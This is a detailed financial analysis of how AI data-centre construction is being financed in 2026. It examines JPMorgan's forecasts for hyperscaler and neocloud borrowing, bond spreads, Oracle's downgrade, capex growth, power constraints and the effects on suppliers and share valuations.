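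Microsoft comes closest to paying for its data centres without debt. It has not sold a bond since 2017, and its operating cash flow still covered its capex in September 2026. However, it can avoid selling bonds partly because its landlords do some of the borrowing. Its lease commitments that were not yet on the balance sheet rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year, according to the debt-market news service 9fin.

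Alphabet could also avoid borrowing by building less. Cutting capex by 18% would have closed its cash gap in the third quarter. It also raised money that quarter without borrowing, by selling shares. Amazon's gap over the year to September was about 20% of its capex.

Contracts limit how quickly a company can cut spending. At the end of March 2026, Meta had committed to $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun and another $237.67 billion of contracts that it could not cancel, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). The payments are spread over many years, with some leases starting as late as 2036, but Meta must make them even if lenders become wary or demand for AI is lower than expected.

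Oracle has much less choice. S&P had lowered its credit rating by August, and the spreads on its bonds were close to those of high-yield debt, 金融界 reported. JPMorgan had also identified seven more data centre projects likely to borrow in the high-grade market, four of them for Oracle's work with OpenAI. If Oracle stopped building, it could lose the OpenAI revenue it needs to repay its existing debt. JPMorgan still recommended Oracle's bonds, but because they were cheap compared with other hyperscalers' bonds.

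The argument does not apply to neoclouds, because they have no large older business to pay for construction. They can sell shares, but bad news about AI demand would probably lower their share prices just as lenders withdrew.

Hyperscalers would face a milder version of the same problem. They would most want to reduce debt if AI revenue disappointed, when their cash flow and share prices might also be falling. Savings would help, but JPMorgan expected them to be borrowing in 2027 because their capex would exceed their operating cash flow. They could still stop ordering new data centres, which would protect their own lenders but hurt developers and neoclouds that need new contracts to refinance their loans.

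## How the debt markets held up after June 2026

JPMorgan's second premise, that the debt markets are holding, is true if builders can sell their bonds, can afford the spreads investors demand, and do not have to cut construction for lack of money. It can be true for some borrowers and not others, because Amazon could easily pay an interest rate that would bankrupt a neocloud. In the five months after JPMorgan's outlook, investors became much choosier about which builders they would fund.

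### Strong demand in June

In J.P. Morgan's mid-year podcast, Bassi described credit spreads as broadly stable in the first half of 2026 and thought they were unlikely to narrow further. The best-known evidence of demand came on 15 June, when Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale in five years. It had planned to sell $20 billion, but investors placed orders for as much as $85 billion, according to Mealha's *Nvidia raises over €21.5bn in first bond sale since 2021* (2026). The spread on the 30-year bonds, the longest in the sale, fell by 0.25 percentage points to 0.65 as orders grew, according to *Nvidia joins AI borrowing frenzy with $25 million bond sale* (2026), whose title should say "billion".

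Nvidia's sale, however, is weak evidence about companies that need to borrow. Analysts expected Nvidia to generate more than $200 billion of free cash flow that financial year. According to Reuters' *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (2026), Nvidia's main aim was to set a benchmark for its borrowing costs, and it capped the sale at $25 billion to keep the spread low. It also sold just after a framework deal between the United States and Iran had brought investment-grade spreads to their narrowest since early February. J.P. Morgan was one of the three banks managing the sale.

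SpaceX, the rocket company that also rents out data-centre capacity, was a harder test because it has a BBB rating and its free cash flow in 2025 was about minus $14 billion. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* (2026) reports that investors still ordered nearly $89 billion of its bonds in June, when it sold $25 billion.

The hyperscalers had sold about $170 billion of bonds by 26 June, more than a third of them in currencies other than the dollar, according to Aviva Investors' *Bond Voyage* (2026). Amazon borrowed in Canadian dollars for the first time. Alphabet sold bonds in yen, euros, Swiss francs and pounds, including £1 billion of 100-year bonds, and investors placed orders for nearly ten times that amount. Jackson and Liu saw the borrowing in other currencies as sensible management, but also as a tacit admission that buyers of dollar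 bonds could not comfortably absorb everything the companies wanted to sell.

### Higher prices from July

In June and July, investors had to absorb about $75 billion of extra bonds, and spreads on some hyperscalers' bonds widened by around 0.15 percentage points. 金融界 took these figures from a JPMorgan note of 7 August, by which time spreads had partly recovered. SpaceX's bonds traded poorly despite the earlier rush of orders, and so did Amazon's.

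The change cost borrowers very little. An extra 0.15 percentage points on $75 billion is about $113 million a year, while Amazon alone generates $168 billion of operating cash flow. Investors had more to lose, because a 30-year bond's price falls by about 2% when its spread rises by 0.15 points. On a bond like Nvidia's, that loss would cancel roughly three years of the extra yield. Investors who bought in June therefore had good reason to ask for a better price next time.

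In the first half of the year, orders for hyperscalers' bonds in the United States had averaged 3.5 to 4.5 times the amount on sale. Jackson and Liu report that orders for the first surprise sale of the second half were only 1.4 times the amount on sale, which was still enough to sell the bonds. Technology companies' spreads, which had long been narrower than the investment-grade average, were now wider. Fortune (2026) cited a similar warning from S&P Global, which thought investors were growing wary of rising debt at companies once known for reliable cash flow.

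JPMorgan's analysts replied that investors still had room to buy but wanted better prices. According to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*, they found that insurers, which buy many long-dated bonds, had not yet reached their limits on how much of each hyperscaler's debt they could own. Erica Spear, who led the 7 August note, also thought investors were more worried about future supply than about the companies' ability to repay.

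Bond supply cannot fully explain the wider spreads. Meta had sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026, well under half of Amazon's total, yet its spreads widened significantly relative to other hyperscalers'. Aviva Investors noted that Meta's longer bonds traded in line with those of many BBB-rated companies, although Meta is rated AA−. Aviva attributed this to Meta's heavy capex, its less diversified business and doubts about its AI revenue. Jackson and Liu also found that hyperscalers' spreads had closely followed their free cash flow. If investors are worried about cash flow, a pause in bond sales will not be enough to reassure them.

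### Oracle's downgrade

On 9 July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, partly citing its surging capex (FactSet, 2026). In *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*, Tiarsmith (2026) put Oracle's capex at $55.7 billion and its operating cash flow at $32 billion, a gap of almost $24 billion, and cited a projection that Oracle's free cash flow would stay negative through 2029.

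The rating matters because many funds are allowed to own only investment-grade bonds. If S&P and its rivals all rated Oracle below that level, those funds would probably have to sell, and Oracle would have to borrow in the smaller and more expensive high-yield market. A downgrade could also hurt developers, since the rating of a project like the Michigan campus depends on Oracle's ability to pay rent. Oracle has also been raising money from shareholders. It sold $5 billion of preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares, and planned to sell another $20 billion of shares during 2026.

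JPMorgan's experts disagreed about Oracle. In *Rear Window*, Cembalest (2026) recalled calling Oracle's debt overpriced in September 2025 and showed that the cost of insuring it against default had risen sharply since. Spear's team still recommended the bonds in August. It said it was willing to be patient, and it expected Oracle's new projects with OpenAI to find lenders. The downgrade had raised Oracle's borrowing costs, but the bank did not expect this to stop construction.

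### The neocloud scare in October

Neoclouds pay for chips long before the chips bring in revenue. In October, rising interest rates on high-yield debt made investors doubt that neoclouds could keep funding that gap. JPMorgan responded that neoclouds were only a small part of the industry. It expected the listed ones to generate about $30 billion of operating cash flow in 2026 and spend $80 billion, according to 许, in *摩根大通：新云厂商融资承压难撼AI基建周期，科技板块今年仍有4000亿美元盈余*. The shortfall of roughly $50 billion was less than 3% of the technology industry's total spending.

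The bank thought neoclouds might have to rely less on corporate debt and more on selling shares and on debt tied to individual projects. Because computing power was scarce, they might also be able to pass some of their higher costs on to customers.

The bank's fallback, in which hyperscalers take over the neoclouds' building plans, supports its spending forecast but is less reassuring for the neoclouds' lenders. A neocloud must repay the debt on its existing data centres even if a hyperscaler builds the next one. The hyperscaler might also have to sell more bonds when investors were already demanding better prices.

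Much of the alarm concerned CoreWeave. According to a 华尔街见闻 headline of 20 October, linked from 许's article, Wall Street was trying to calm panic about the company by arguing that its troubles did not discredit the whole AI cycle.

A few days earlier, according to another headline linked there, the data-centre company AirTrunk had postponed the $1.5 billion listing of a real estate investment trust, a company that owns property and pays most of its rental income to shareholders. AirTrunk, which belongs to the investment firm Blackstone, had raised the yield it offered to 6% but still could not find buyers. US government bonds were yielding 5.2%, so the trust offered less than one percentage point more for a much riskier investment.

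AirTrunk was trying to sell shares in a trust, so its failure does not show that lenders had stopped buying data-centre bonds. But developers can sell finished buildings to such trusts and use the money to repay construction loans. If trusts become harder to list, the developers' lenders may have to wait longer for repayment or lend again.

### A calm market and nervous AI investors

Daily Chartbook published *Credit spreads on hyperscalers and big chip companies have blown out* (2026) on 12 November. Less than three weeks later, Brill's *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) reported that investment-grade spreads were only in the high 70s in basis points and that heavy AI borrowing had not affected the broader market. Brill manages bonds for the investment firm Invesco, which may own some of this debt.

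Both descriptions can be correct because AI companies are still a small part of the market. Six hyperscalers made up about 5% of the main US investment-grade index in September, 金融界 reported. If their spreads rose by 50 basis points and all others stayed the same, the index's average spread would rise by only 2.5 basis points. Stable index spreads are poor evidence that investors are comfortable with AI debt. The same applies to JPMorgan's June remarks about stable spreads.

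Brill found investors still willing to lend, but on stricter terms. They increasingly wanted borrowers to repay principal sooner and preferred completed data centres to ones under construction. They also asked for stronger leases and more collateral. Invesco was holding some money back because it expected AI bonds to become cheaper. If many large investors do the same, borrowers will have to offer higher yields.

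Hyperscalers had not cut construction by the end of November. Their capex was still growing quickly, and Amazon planned to spend significantly more in 2027. By the three tests at the start, the debt markets were holding up for the largest companies, though Oracle was under strain. The high-yield market was a less reliable source of money for neoclouds, but JPMorgan thought they had other options.

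### Comparing the borrowing forecasts

JPMorgan's forecasts for borrowing in 2026 count different things, so the fast rise they seem to show is not a like-for-like comparison. Estrada reported that in June the bank expected hyperscalers to issue $150 billion of bonds in the United States and another $100 billion abroad. Those figures almost certainly cover the whole year. The companies had already sold $107 billion in dollars and roughly $63 billion in other currencies by 26 June, so if the forecast had covered only the second half, the total for the year would have been about $420 billion, far above JPMorgan's later forecast.

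The August forecast was $317 billion, including about $85 billion for data-centre projects. That leaves $232 billion for the hyperscalers' own bonds. If both forecasts cover all currencies, the estimate for those bonds fell from $250 billion to $232 billion. If the August figure covers only dollar bonds, the estimate rose from $150 billion to $232 billion.

Actual bond sales support the first reading. Brill's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle add up to about $229 billion, with $158 billion in dollars and about $71 billion in other currencies. Microsoft sold none. The June forecast was therefore close for dollar bonds and too high for foreign-currency ones.

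Other institutions' forecasts differ even more in scope. Morgan Stanley's forecast, reported in Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026), covers AI-related debt worldwide. Borrowers had already issued $236 billion of this debt by the end of May.

| Forecast for 2026 | Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, reported by Estrada | June | $250 billion | Hyperscalers' bonds in the US and abroad |
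| JPMorgan, reported by Estrada | June | $170 billion | Other data-centre and chip companies |
| JPMorgan, reported by 金融界 | August | $317 billion | Hyperscalers' bonds, including data-centre projects |
| Jackson and Liu | August | $279 billion | Five hyperscalers' corporate bonds |
| S&P Global, reported by Fortune | July | $400 billion | Hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia |
| Wells Fargo, reported by Neuberger Berman | June | $350 billion | Technology companies' investment-grade bonds |
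| Morgan Stanley, reported by Reuters | June | Nearly $570 billion | AI-related debt worldwide |

Hyperscalers' bond sales slowed sharply after late June. The companies had sold about $170 billion of their own bonds by 26 June, but Brill's total implies only about $59 billion after that. The slowdown would be smaller if Brill's figures omit the most recent sales. In August, JPMorgan expected Meta to return to the market after its third-quarter results, but Brill's total for Meta was still $25 billion, as it had been in June.

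Hyperscalers may have sold fewer bonds because investors were demanding better terms, or because the companies had already raised the money they needed. In June, JPMorgan suspected that companies were borrowing early to build up cash in case conditions worsened, according to 东方财富网. Companies that did so could wait out a difficult market for a few months. But because capex exceeds operating cash flow, their cash will run down, and they will eventually have to borrow again, sell more shares or spend less.

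### How analysts estimate the room for more debt

JPMorgan's estimates of how much more hyperscalers could borrow, $1.7 trillion in August and $1.5 trillion in September, are close but measure different things.

The August estimate, from the bank's research analysts, depends heavily on an assumption about how much of one company's debt investors will hold. Investors usually limit how much of a portfolio they put into one company, so that a single failure cannot ruin them. For example, if the investment-grade market were worth $10 trillion and investors let each of five hyperscalers make up 4% of it, the five could owe $2 trillion in total. If they already owed $500 billion, they could borrow another $1.5 trillion. With a 3% limit, they could borrow only $1 trillion more.

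The analysts noted that the market was far less concentrated than in earlier credit cycles. In June, banks made up about 21% of one leading US index, while the whole technology sector made up 10%. However, banks' debt is spread among many more companies than the hyperscalers' debt.

The September estimate, from Aliaga at the bank's fund-management arm, concerns leverage, which is how much companies owe relative to what they earn. Analysts often measure those earnings as EBITDA, or profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. If investment-grade companies typically owe 2.5 times their EBITDA, a group of companies with EBITDA of $1 trillion and debt of $1 trillion could borrow another $1.5 trillion before reaching that level.

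By this measure the hyperscalers look very safe. Cembalest put Meta's debt at only 0.45 times EBITDA, even including its project companies. According to Brill, hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their annual EBITDA by $323 billion.

But EBITDA leaves out both capex and depreciation, so it does not reflect the cost of building and replacing data centres. A company can therefore look able to borrow much more while spending all its cash on chips. Brill expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027, the same shortfall that JPMorgan's June forecasts imply, before turning positive again by 2029. Borrowing capacity could also shrink just when companies need it. In the example above, a 20% fall in EBITDA would reduce the additional amount the group could borrow from $1.5 trillion to $1 trillion.

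JPMorgan's financing plan includes $2.1 trillion of high-grade bonds, which would use most of this room. By late July, hyperscalers and related companies had sold $225 billion, by S&P's count. That amount plus the $1.7 trillion of remaining room is about $1.9 trillion, slightly less than the plan requires. The market will probably grow over five years, which would create more room, and some bonds in the plan will come from other companies. Still, $1.7 trillion does not leave much room beyond the borrowing that JPMorgan already expected.

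For some borrowers, moreover, a higher interest rate has much the same effect as a shortage of credit. Alphabet can pay investors another half a percentage point and keep building, but the same increase may make the next data centre unprofitable for a neocloud with thin profits, even though lenders have plenty of money.

### Competition with the US Treasury

AI companies also compete for lenders with the US government. Cembalest calculated that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt in 2026 by the end of August, including debt of project companies whose leases they back. According to the article on JPMorgan's website, the long-dated part of this debt was equal to 50% of the Treasury's new long-dated borrowing. Tiarsmith, citing Cembalest, gave the figure as 68%.

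To make the comparison, Cembalest converted long-dated bonds into "ten-year equivalents", which measure how much interest-rate risk investors take on. When rates change, the price of a 30-year bond moves about twice as much as the price of a ten-year bond, so $1 billion of 30-year bonds counts as roughly $2 billion. This explains how the long-dated part of the $320 billion could come to $310 billion. Cembalest then divided the $310 billion by the increase in the government's long-dated debt, also measured in ten-year equivalents.

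The two percentages differ mostly because they imply different amounts of new Treasury borrowing. Cembalest's 50% implies about $620 billion, while Tiarsmith's 68% implies $446 billion. Their figures for the companies are almost the same, at $310 billion and $303 billion. A chart in Cembalest's article is dated 2 September, a day after the article, which suggests that Cembalest revised the calculation and Tiarsmith used the earlier version. If so, 50% is the better figure.

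Even 50% is very high for six companies. They also have few bonds coming due, as Tiarsmith pointed out. Investors can often buy a bank's new bonds with money from its maturing ones, but they have to find new money to buy bonds from hyperscalers.

Cembalest thought this borrowing, along with strong economic growth and government deficits, might be pushing up long-term interest rates. Aliaga thought such worries were exaggerated and argued that access to the bond market could make the AI boom more sustainable because companies would not have to rely entirely on their own cash.

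If Cembalest is right, spreads understate how much AI borrowing raises the builders' own borrowing costs, because company and government rates can rise together while spreads stay narrow. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by roughly 0.5 percentage points between January and the end of August, more than three times as much as some hyperscalers' spreads widened over the summer. Dulake noted in June that when investors doubt government finances, the benchmark government bonds may no longer be quite free of risk. Narrow spreads can then reflect weaker government finances as well as strong companies.

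High yields have also helped to keep investors buying, in Brill's view. At the end of November, investment-grade yields were near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade. But high yields also mean that companies pay more interest on new bonds, and the data centres built with the borrowed money must earn enough to cover that interest.

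## How long the spending can keep growing

JPMorgan's third premise, that the cycle has "room to run", could mean that capex will keep rising or only that it will stay high. The growth could end if borrowing costs rise, investors reach a limit on how much debt they will hold, power or building permits run short, or demand for AI weakens. In June, JPMorgan's figures implied one more year of very fast growth, followed by a slow rise. By late November, the bank expected even more spending in 2027 but almost no growth after that.

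### The November 2026 forecast

Hamid and Rosenbaum's team expected AI capex to nearly double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion. From early 2028, they expected quarterly spending to grow very little or stay flat, 东方财富网 reported on 26 November. According to 中财网, the analysts thought companies might at some point forecast no increase for the next quarter, but could not predict how investors would react. Lenders would at least have a clearer idea of how many new bonds were coming.

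The team expected builders to add 151 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from 2027 to 2031, at a cost of $7 trillion. That is about $46 billion per gigawatt, 11% more than in the November 2025 estimate.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | Probably 2026 to 2030 | 2027 to 2031 |
| Total capex | $5.5 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Debt | $4.1 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Owners' money | $1.4 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
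| Debt as a share of the total | 75% | 59% |

Part of the increase comes from the change of years, because the new total drops 2026, when spending was relatively low, and adds 2031. If the $7 trillion is spread evenly, it comes to $1.4 trillion a year, the same as the forecast for 2027 alone. Spending from 2027 to 2030, the years both forecasts cover, would then be $5.6 trillion, compared with about $4.85 trillion in the June forecast. That is an increase of about 15%, compared with 27% for the full totals.

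The yearly average is only a guide, because the $7 trillion may be the cost of the data centres that open in those five years. If so, companies had already spent some of it in 2026, and the total leaves out money spent in 2031 on data centres that open later.

Sabah's *Yapay zeka yatırımlarında rekor beklenti! JPMorgan 2028'e dikkat çekti* (2026) puts AI companies' high-grade bond issuance for 2026 at $368 billion worldwide. For 2027, JPMorgan's team expected them to raise $450 billion from high-grade bonds, $65 billion from leveraged finance and $25 billion to $35 billion from securitised products, or about $545 billion in total. But $4.1 trillion over five years is $820 billion a year, so at that pace private lenders, banks and others would have to supply the remaining $275 billion or so.

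Builders had already financed most of their 2027 projects, so much of the money they raise in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028. A credit squeeze in 2027 might therefore not slow construction until 2028, and strong capital spending in 2027 will be poor evidence that lenders are still willing to fund new projects.

### Why building now depends more on cash

JPMorgan's full outlook for 2027, published on 2 December, explains why debt makes up a smaller share. According to 东方财富网's *摩根大通2027年展望* (2026), loans covered 70% to 95% of the cost of data-centre and chip projects in 2026. The bank expected most projects from 2027 onwards to borrow only about 60% of their cost, because debt markets were nearing their limit and lenders were becoming more cautious. 60% of $7 trillion is $4.2 trillion, close to the $4.1 trillion forecast.

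Debt is unchanged from June, so the owners have to provide the entire extra $1.5 trillion. A company with $12 billion of its own could build $80 billion of projects if loans covered 85% of the cost, but only $30 billion if they covered 60%. Disappointing cash flow would therefore limit construction much sooner than under the June plan.

JPMorgan expected most of the $2.9 trillion to come from cash that companies generate themselves. If the hyperscalers provided all of it, they would use 55% of the operating cash flow the bank expected them to earn over the five years. That implies total cash flow of about $5.3 trillion, or an average of $1.05 trillion a year. In June, JPMorgan forecast that the hyperscalers' cash flow would be $900 billion in 2027. It would then need to grow by only 8% a year to reach that total. If it were $800 billion in 2027, it would need to grow by 14% a year.

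A 55% share would leave more cash to spare than in 2026, when capex was expected to take essentially all of it, but the figure excludes dividends, debt repayments and capex unrelated to AI. It is also an average. If the owners contributed the same amount each year, their share would be about 64% of the $900 billion in 2027.

In August, the bank estimated that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade bonds. At $450 billion a year, AI companies would sell that much in less than four years, though not all of the sellers would be hyperscalers. The estimate may therefore conflict less than it seems with the warning that debt markets were near capacity.

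The bank also expected lenders to finance more chips and relatively less of the equipment around them. By 2031, borrowing for GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, could be four times as large as borrowing for power equipment.

Because chips lose value quickly, many lenders want a stronger company to promise payment if the borrower cannot pay. JPMorgan counted about $372 billion of such credit support in the AI industry, including $267 billion for GPUs. These promises can turn a high-yield loan into a high-grade bond, which gives the borrower access to a much larger market. But if a neocloud fails, its supplier or biggest customer may have to pay its debt.

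The owners' burden would ease if AI began to pay for itself. Developers of large language models were earning almost $150 billion a year. The industry could not yet cover a considerable part of the owners' share from its own operations, but JPMorgan thought it could by 2028.

### How flat quarters can produce a 19% rise

The December outlook also includes a forecast from the bank's equity researchers. They expected capex at seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX) to rise from $914 billion in 2026 to $1.706 trillion in 2027, up 87%, and to $2.03 trillion in 2028, up another 19%.

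These figures are higher than the $1.4 trillion because they include everything the seven companies buy, from warehouses to rockets. The 19% growth in 2028 is compatible with flat quarterly spending. Suppose the seven companies spend $350 billion, $400 billion, $450 billion and $500 billion in the four quarters of 2027, or $1.7 trillion in total. If they then spend $500 billion in every quarter of 2028, the total is $2 trillion. Annual spending rises by 18%, although quarterly spending stopped growing at the end of 2027.

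If AI capex followed the same pattern, reaching $1.4 trillion in 2027 and growing 18% in 2028, only about $3.95 trillion of the forecast $7 trillion would be left for the next three years. Spending in those years would have to average $1.32 trillion, a fifth below the 2028 level. Unless the $7 trillion leaves out some of the later spending, the forecast implies that annual spending will either level off immediately or rise somewhat further and then decline.

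### Dearer money

In June, JPMorgan expected the US Federal Reserve to leave interest rates unchanged until 2027. Jay Barry, its head of global rate strategy, said on the bank's mid-year podcast that the forecast had one rise "penciled in for the second half of 2027".

That forecast held for about three months. The top of the Fed's target range has been 4.00% since 17 September, and by late November futures prices implied a 96% chance of another rise in December, according to Ehsan (2026), in *JPMorgan Says the Biggest Risk to Stocks in 2027 Is the Fed*. In its December outlook, JPMorgan expected quarter-point rises in December, January and March, which would take the range to 4.50% to 4.75%, and it expected the range to stay there.

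These rises need not make long-term borrowing much more expensive, because investors had already prepared for them. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 4.92% on 23 November, down from 5.31% in early October. JPMorgan expected it to rise to 5.10% in early 2027, then fall to 4.95% by the end of the year.

Even so, riskier builders have narrow profit margins. 东方财富网 reports that private credit, high-yield bonds and leveraged loans cost about 10% a year, while a leased data centre earns 11% to 12% of its construction cost. Paying half a percentage point more in interest would use up between a quarter and a half of that margin. Companies that can sell high-grade bonds pay about 6.55%, so the same increase would use up only about a tenth of their margin.

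Once borrowers have raised the full $4.1 trillion, each extra percentage point of interest would cost them $41 billion a year, only about 4% of the cash flow that JPMorgan's forecast implies for the hyperscalers. Higher rates are therefore more likely to change who builds data centres than to stop construction.

JPMorgan nevertheless named excessive tightening by central banks as the main risk for 2027. It was concerned that higher rates could lower share prices and make credit scarcer at the same time. Companies would then cut capex, which would reduce their suppliers' profits and could push share prices down again. For 2027 and 2028, the bank put a 30% probability on tighter money causing financial stress and forcing the Fed to stop raising rates, and 15% on aggressive rate rises causing a global recession. It added that the past episodes of stress it used for comparison had not led to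 recession.

The bank said in the same outlook that the AI cycle was far from over. It argued that businesses and households were still at an early stage of using AI, and that existing computing capacity could meet only part of the potential demand. That may be right, but potential demand in 2030 will not help a neocloud refinance a loan in 2027.

### Power and permits

Adding 151 gigawatts in five years means about 30 gigawatts a year, up from about 24 in the November 2025 forecast. At full load, all 151 gigawatts would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly 30% of current US consumption, although builders would spread the capacity around the world.

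JPMorgan's December outlook lists power supply, grid connections, building approvals and pressure from local regulators as limits on construction. The bank thought these limits would slow the spending without weakening demand. If builders could connect only 20 gigawatts a year, they would need seven and a half years to complete the 151 gigawatts. At $46 billion per gigawatt, they would spend about $930 billion a year, a third less than JPMorgan expected for 2027.

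Local opposition can stop a project before construction if a council refuses permission. A delay after construction costs the developer more. At $15 million per megawatt, a one-gigawatt building costs $15 billion without its chips. If the developer borrowed 60% of that and then waited a year for a grid connection, it would owe about $590 million in interest at the high-grade rate, or $900 million at 10%, and might receive no rent during that year.

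A power shortage protects the owners of data centres that are already running, because customers have fewer alternatives and rents stay high. Weaker demand would reduce both construction and rents. Flat capex in 2028 could therefore be good or bad news for existing owners, and the price of renting older chips would help show which.

### Rival forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Other forecasters also expected spending to grow in 2027 and then slow down, but they disagreed widely about how fast.

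| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, AI financing team | Nearly doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Little or no quarterly growth | AI capex |
| JPMorgan, equity researchers | Up 87%, to $1.706 trillion | Up 19% | Seven companies |
| Goldman Sachs | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | Not reported | Hyperscalers |
| Entext | Up about 25% | Not reported | AI capex |
| Morgan Stanley | Not reported | Up 12% | Cloud companies |
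| Capital Economics | Slower growth | Down about 10% | AI investment |

Goldman's figures imply that hyperscalers spent $800 billion in 2026. If that spending grew by 25%, the rate forecast by the London research firm Entext, it would reach $1 trillion. If it grew by 87%, it would reach about $1.5 trillion. The $500 billion difference in a single year is larger than the total value of high-grade bonds that JPMorgan expected AI companies to sell in 2027.

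JPMorgan's forecast for 2027 is among the highest. Its analysts expected AI capex to nearly double again, after hyperscaler spending roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. But Stephanie Doyle, a portfolio manager at the bank's fund-management arm, said on Bloomberg Intelligence's podcast *JPMorgan Is Wary of Another Big Leap in AI-Related Spending* that it would be "a little bit of a red flag" if capex kept growing as fast as it had between those years.

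The consultancy Capital Economics was the most pessimistic. Its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, calculated that annual AI revenue from outside customers would have to rise tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending, according to 新浪财经's *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026). She thought this was possible, but only if AI replaced existing businesses and workers much faster than it had so far. Her tenfold figure is close to the roughly ninefold increase implied by the loan formula and by what customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. Her forecast of a decline therefore depends mostly on doubts about how quickly revenue can grow, while JPMorgan's forecast of a plateau depends more on the supply of money.

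A few early signs of restraint appeared in Asia. The Chinese technology company Alibaba said it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and its rival Tencent had begun to consider how to get more from its AI spending in 2028. Two companies are weak evidence about AI spending worldwide, particularly as American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

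### What a fall would do to the economy

Redwood expected the 2028 decline to take only about 0.1 percentage points off US economic growth. The effect is small because the United States imports much of the equipment. *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, explains that imports offset much of the boom's contribution to GDP, so they would also limit the damage to GDP if spending fell. For example, if companies spent $100 billion less and two-thirds of that would have gone on imports, the direct loss to US GDP would be about $33 billion, or roughly 0.1%.

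Lower household spending could be a larger problem. Econbrowser cites an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for every dollar they lose on shares. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in the stock market would reduce consumption by $81 billion, more than twice the direct loss in the example. But consumption was growing by 2.5% a year, so this alone would not make it shrink.

Capital Economics did not expect a recession either, provided demand for AI services held up. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports two of its reasons: data-centre projects take a long time to finish, and technology companies have hired relatively few people. The firm saw more danger for Taiwan and South Korea, which make the equipment.

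### Why a plateau hurts suppliers

A supplier can lose sales even if its customers never cut their spending. Suppose data-centre owners buy $100 billion of chips in the first year and $200 billion in each year after that. The chipmaker needs new factories to double its output, and each extra $100 billion of annual output requires $50 billion of chipmaking machines.

| Year | Chip sales | Increase in chip sales | Sales of machines for new factories |
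|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 billion | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $0 | $0 |

Chip sales hold steady in the third year, but the machine maker loses all its sales for new factories and has only repairs and replacements left. If the chipmaker had expected growth to continue and built enough factories to sell $300 billion of chips, it would also be paying for capacity of which a third stood idle.

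Makers of cooling systems, generators and other building equipment also risk losing sales even if total AI spending stays at $1.4 trillion a year. If chips rose from half of that spending to 60%, as Hamid expected, spending on everything else would fall from $700 billion to $560 billion, cutting those suppliers' sales by 20%.

Asian exporters are especially exposed to a slowdown in AI investment. South Korea's exports in July 2026 were 62.9% higher than a year earlier, and semiconductors and computer equipment accounted for more than 80% of the increase, according to 第一财经's *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (2026). The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors economies in South-East Asia along with China, Japan and South Korea, modelled a scenario in which AI investment keeps growing, but only at the slower pace of 2024. The region's economic growth would fall from a forecast 4.1% in 2026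 to 2.5% in 2027, the lowest rate since the Asian financial crisis of 1997, excluding the pandemic.

JPMorgan did not think suppliers had reached that point. According to 钛媒体's *摩根大通策略师：AI交易料将在2027年再度带来强劲回报*, Rajiv Batra, who leads the bank's Asian equity strategy, said on 30 November that it saw no build-up of unsold stock, shortening of delivery times or excessive expansion of capacity. These are sensible signs to watch for, but they may come late. During a shortage, customers often order more than they need to secure a place in the queue. Delivery times can then stay long until customers start cancelling, and by then suppliers may already have built factories to meet the inflated orders.

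The bank's profit forecasts have little margin for such a mistake. It expected semiconductor companies to provide about 60% of the growth in S&P 500 profits in 2027 and 42% in 2028, when it expected their customers' quarterly spending to level off.

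## Share prices and the comparison with past investment booms

AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Anyone who owned an ordinary American index fund therefore had a large stake in AI. JPMorgan's three premises concern profits, debt and construction, so all of them could be true even if investors had paid far too much for the shares.

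### How expensive shares were

Investors often compare a share's price with the company's yearly profit. A share that costs $200 and earns $10 a year has a price-to-earnings ratio of 20. Because profits swing from year to year, the cyclically adjusted ratio, or CAPE, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. The Bank of England inverts CAPE to get a yield, then subtracts the yield on government bonds after inflation. If CAPE is 40, shares yield 2.5%. If bonds yield 2% after inflation, the excess yield on shares is 0.5 percentage points, so investors get little reward for the extra risk.

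In June, the excess yield on the S&P 500 was falling towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. The measure overstates how expensive fast-growing companies are, because it uses profits from earlier years, when they were much lower. But the Bank also found very low excess yields when it used forecast profits three years ahead. When it excluded 30 AI-related shares from a JPMorgan list, the excess yield on the rest was around its lowest since 2007, so AI was only part of the reason American shares were expensive.

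A cruder measure, the Buffett indicator, divides the total value of American shares by US GDP. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jamie Dimon sees ‘gung-ho’ attitude and ‘exuberance’ in markets* that it had recently reached 230%. The investor Warren Buffett wrote in 2001 that buying shares when the ratio neared 200% was "playing with fire". However, the Bank's measure is better evidence, because American companies now earn much of their profit abroad, which raises their value without raising US GDP.

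Much of the rise in AI shares followed a rise in profits. The main index of semiconductor companies gained 97% between the start of the year and late June. Estrada reported that quarterly revenue at the memory-chip maker Micron had grown by 346% in a year, and profit almost fifteenfold to $28.2 billion.

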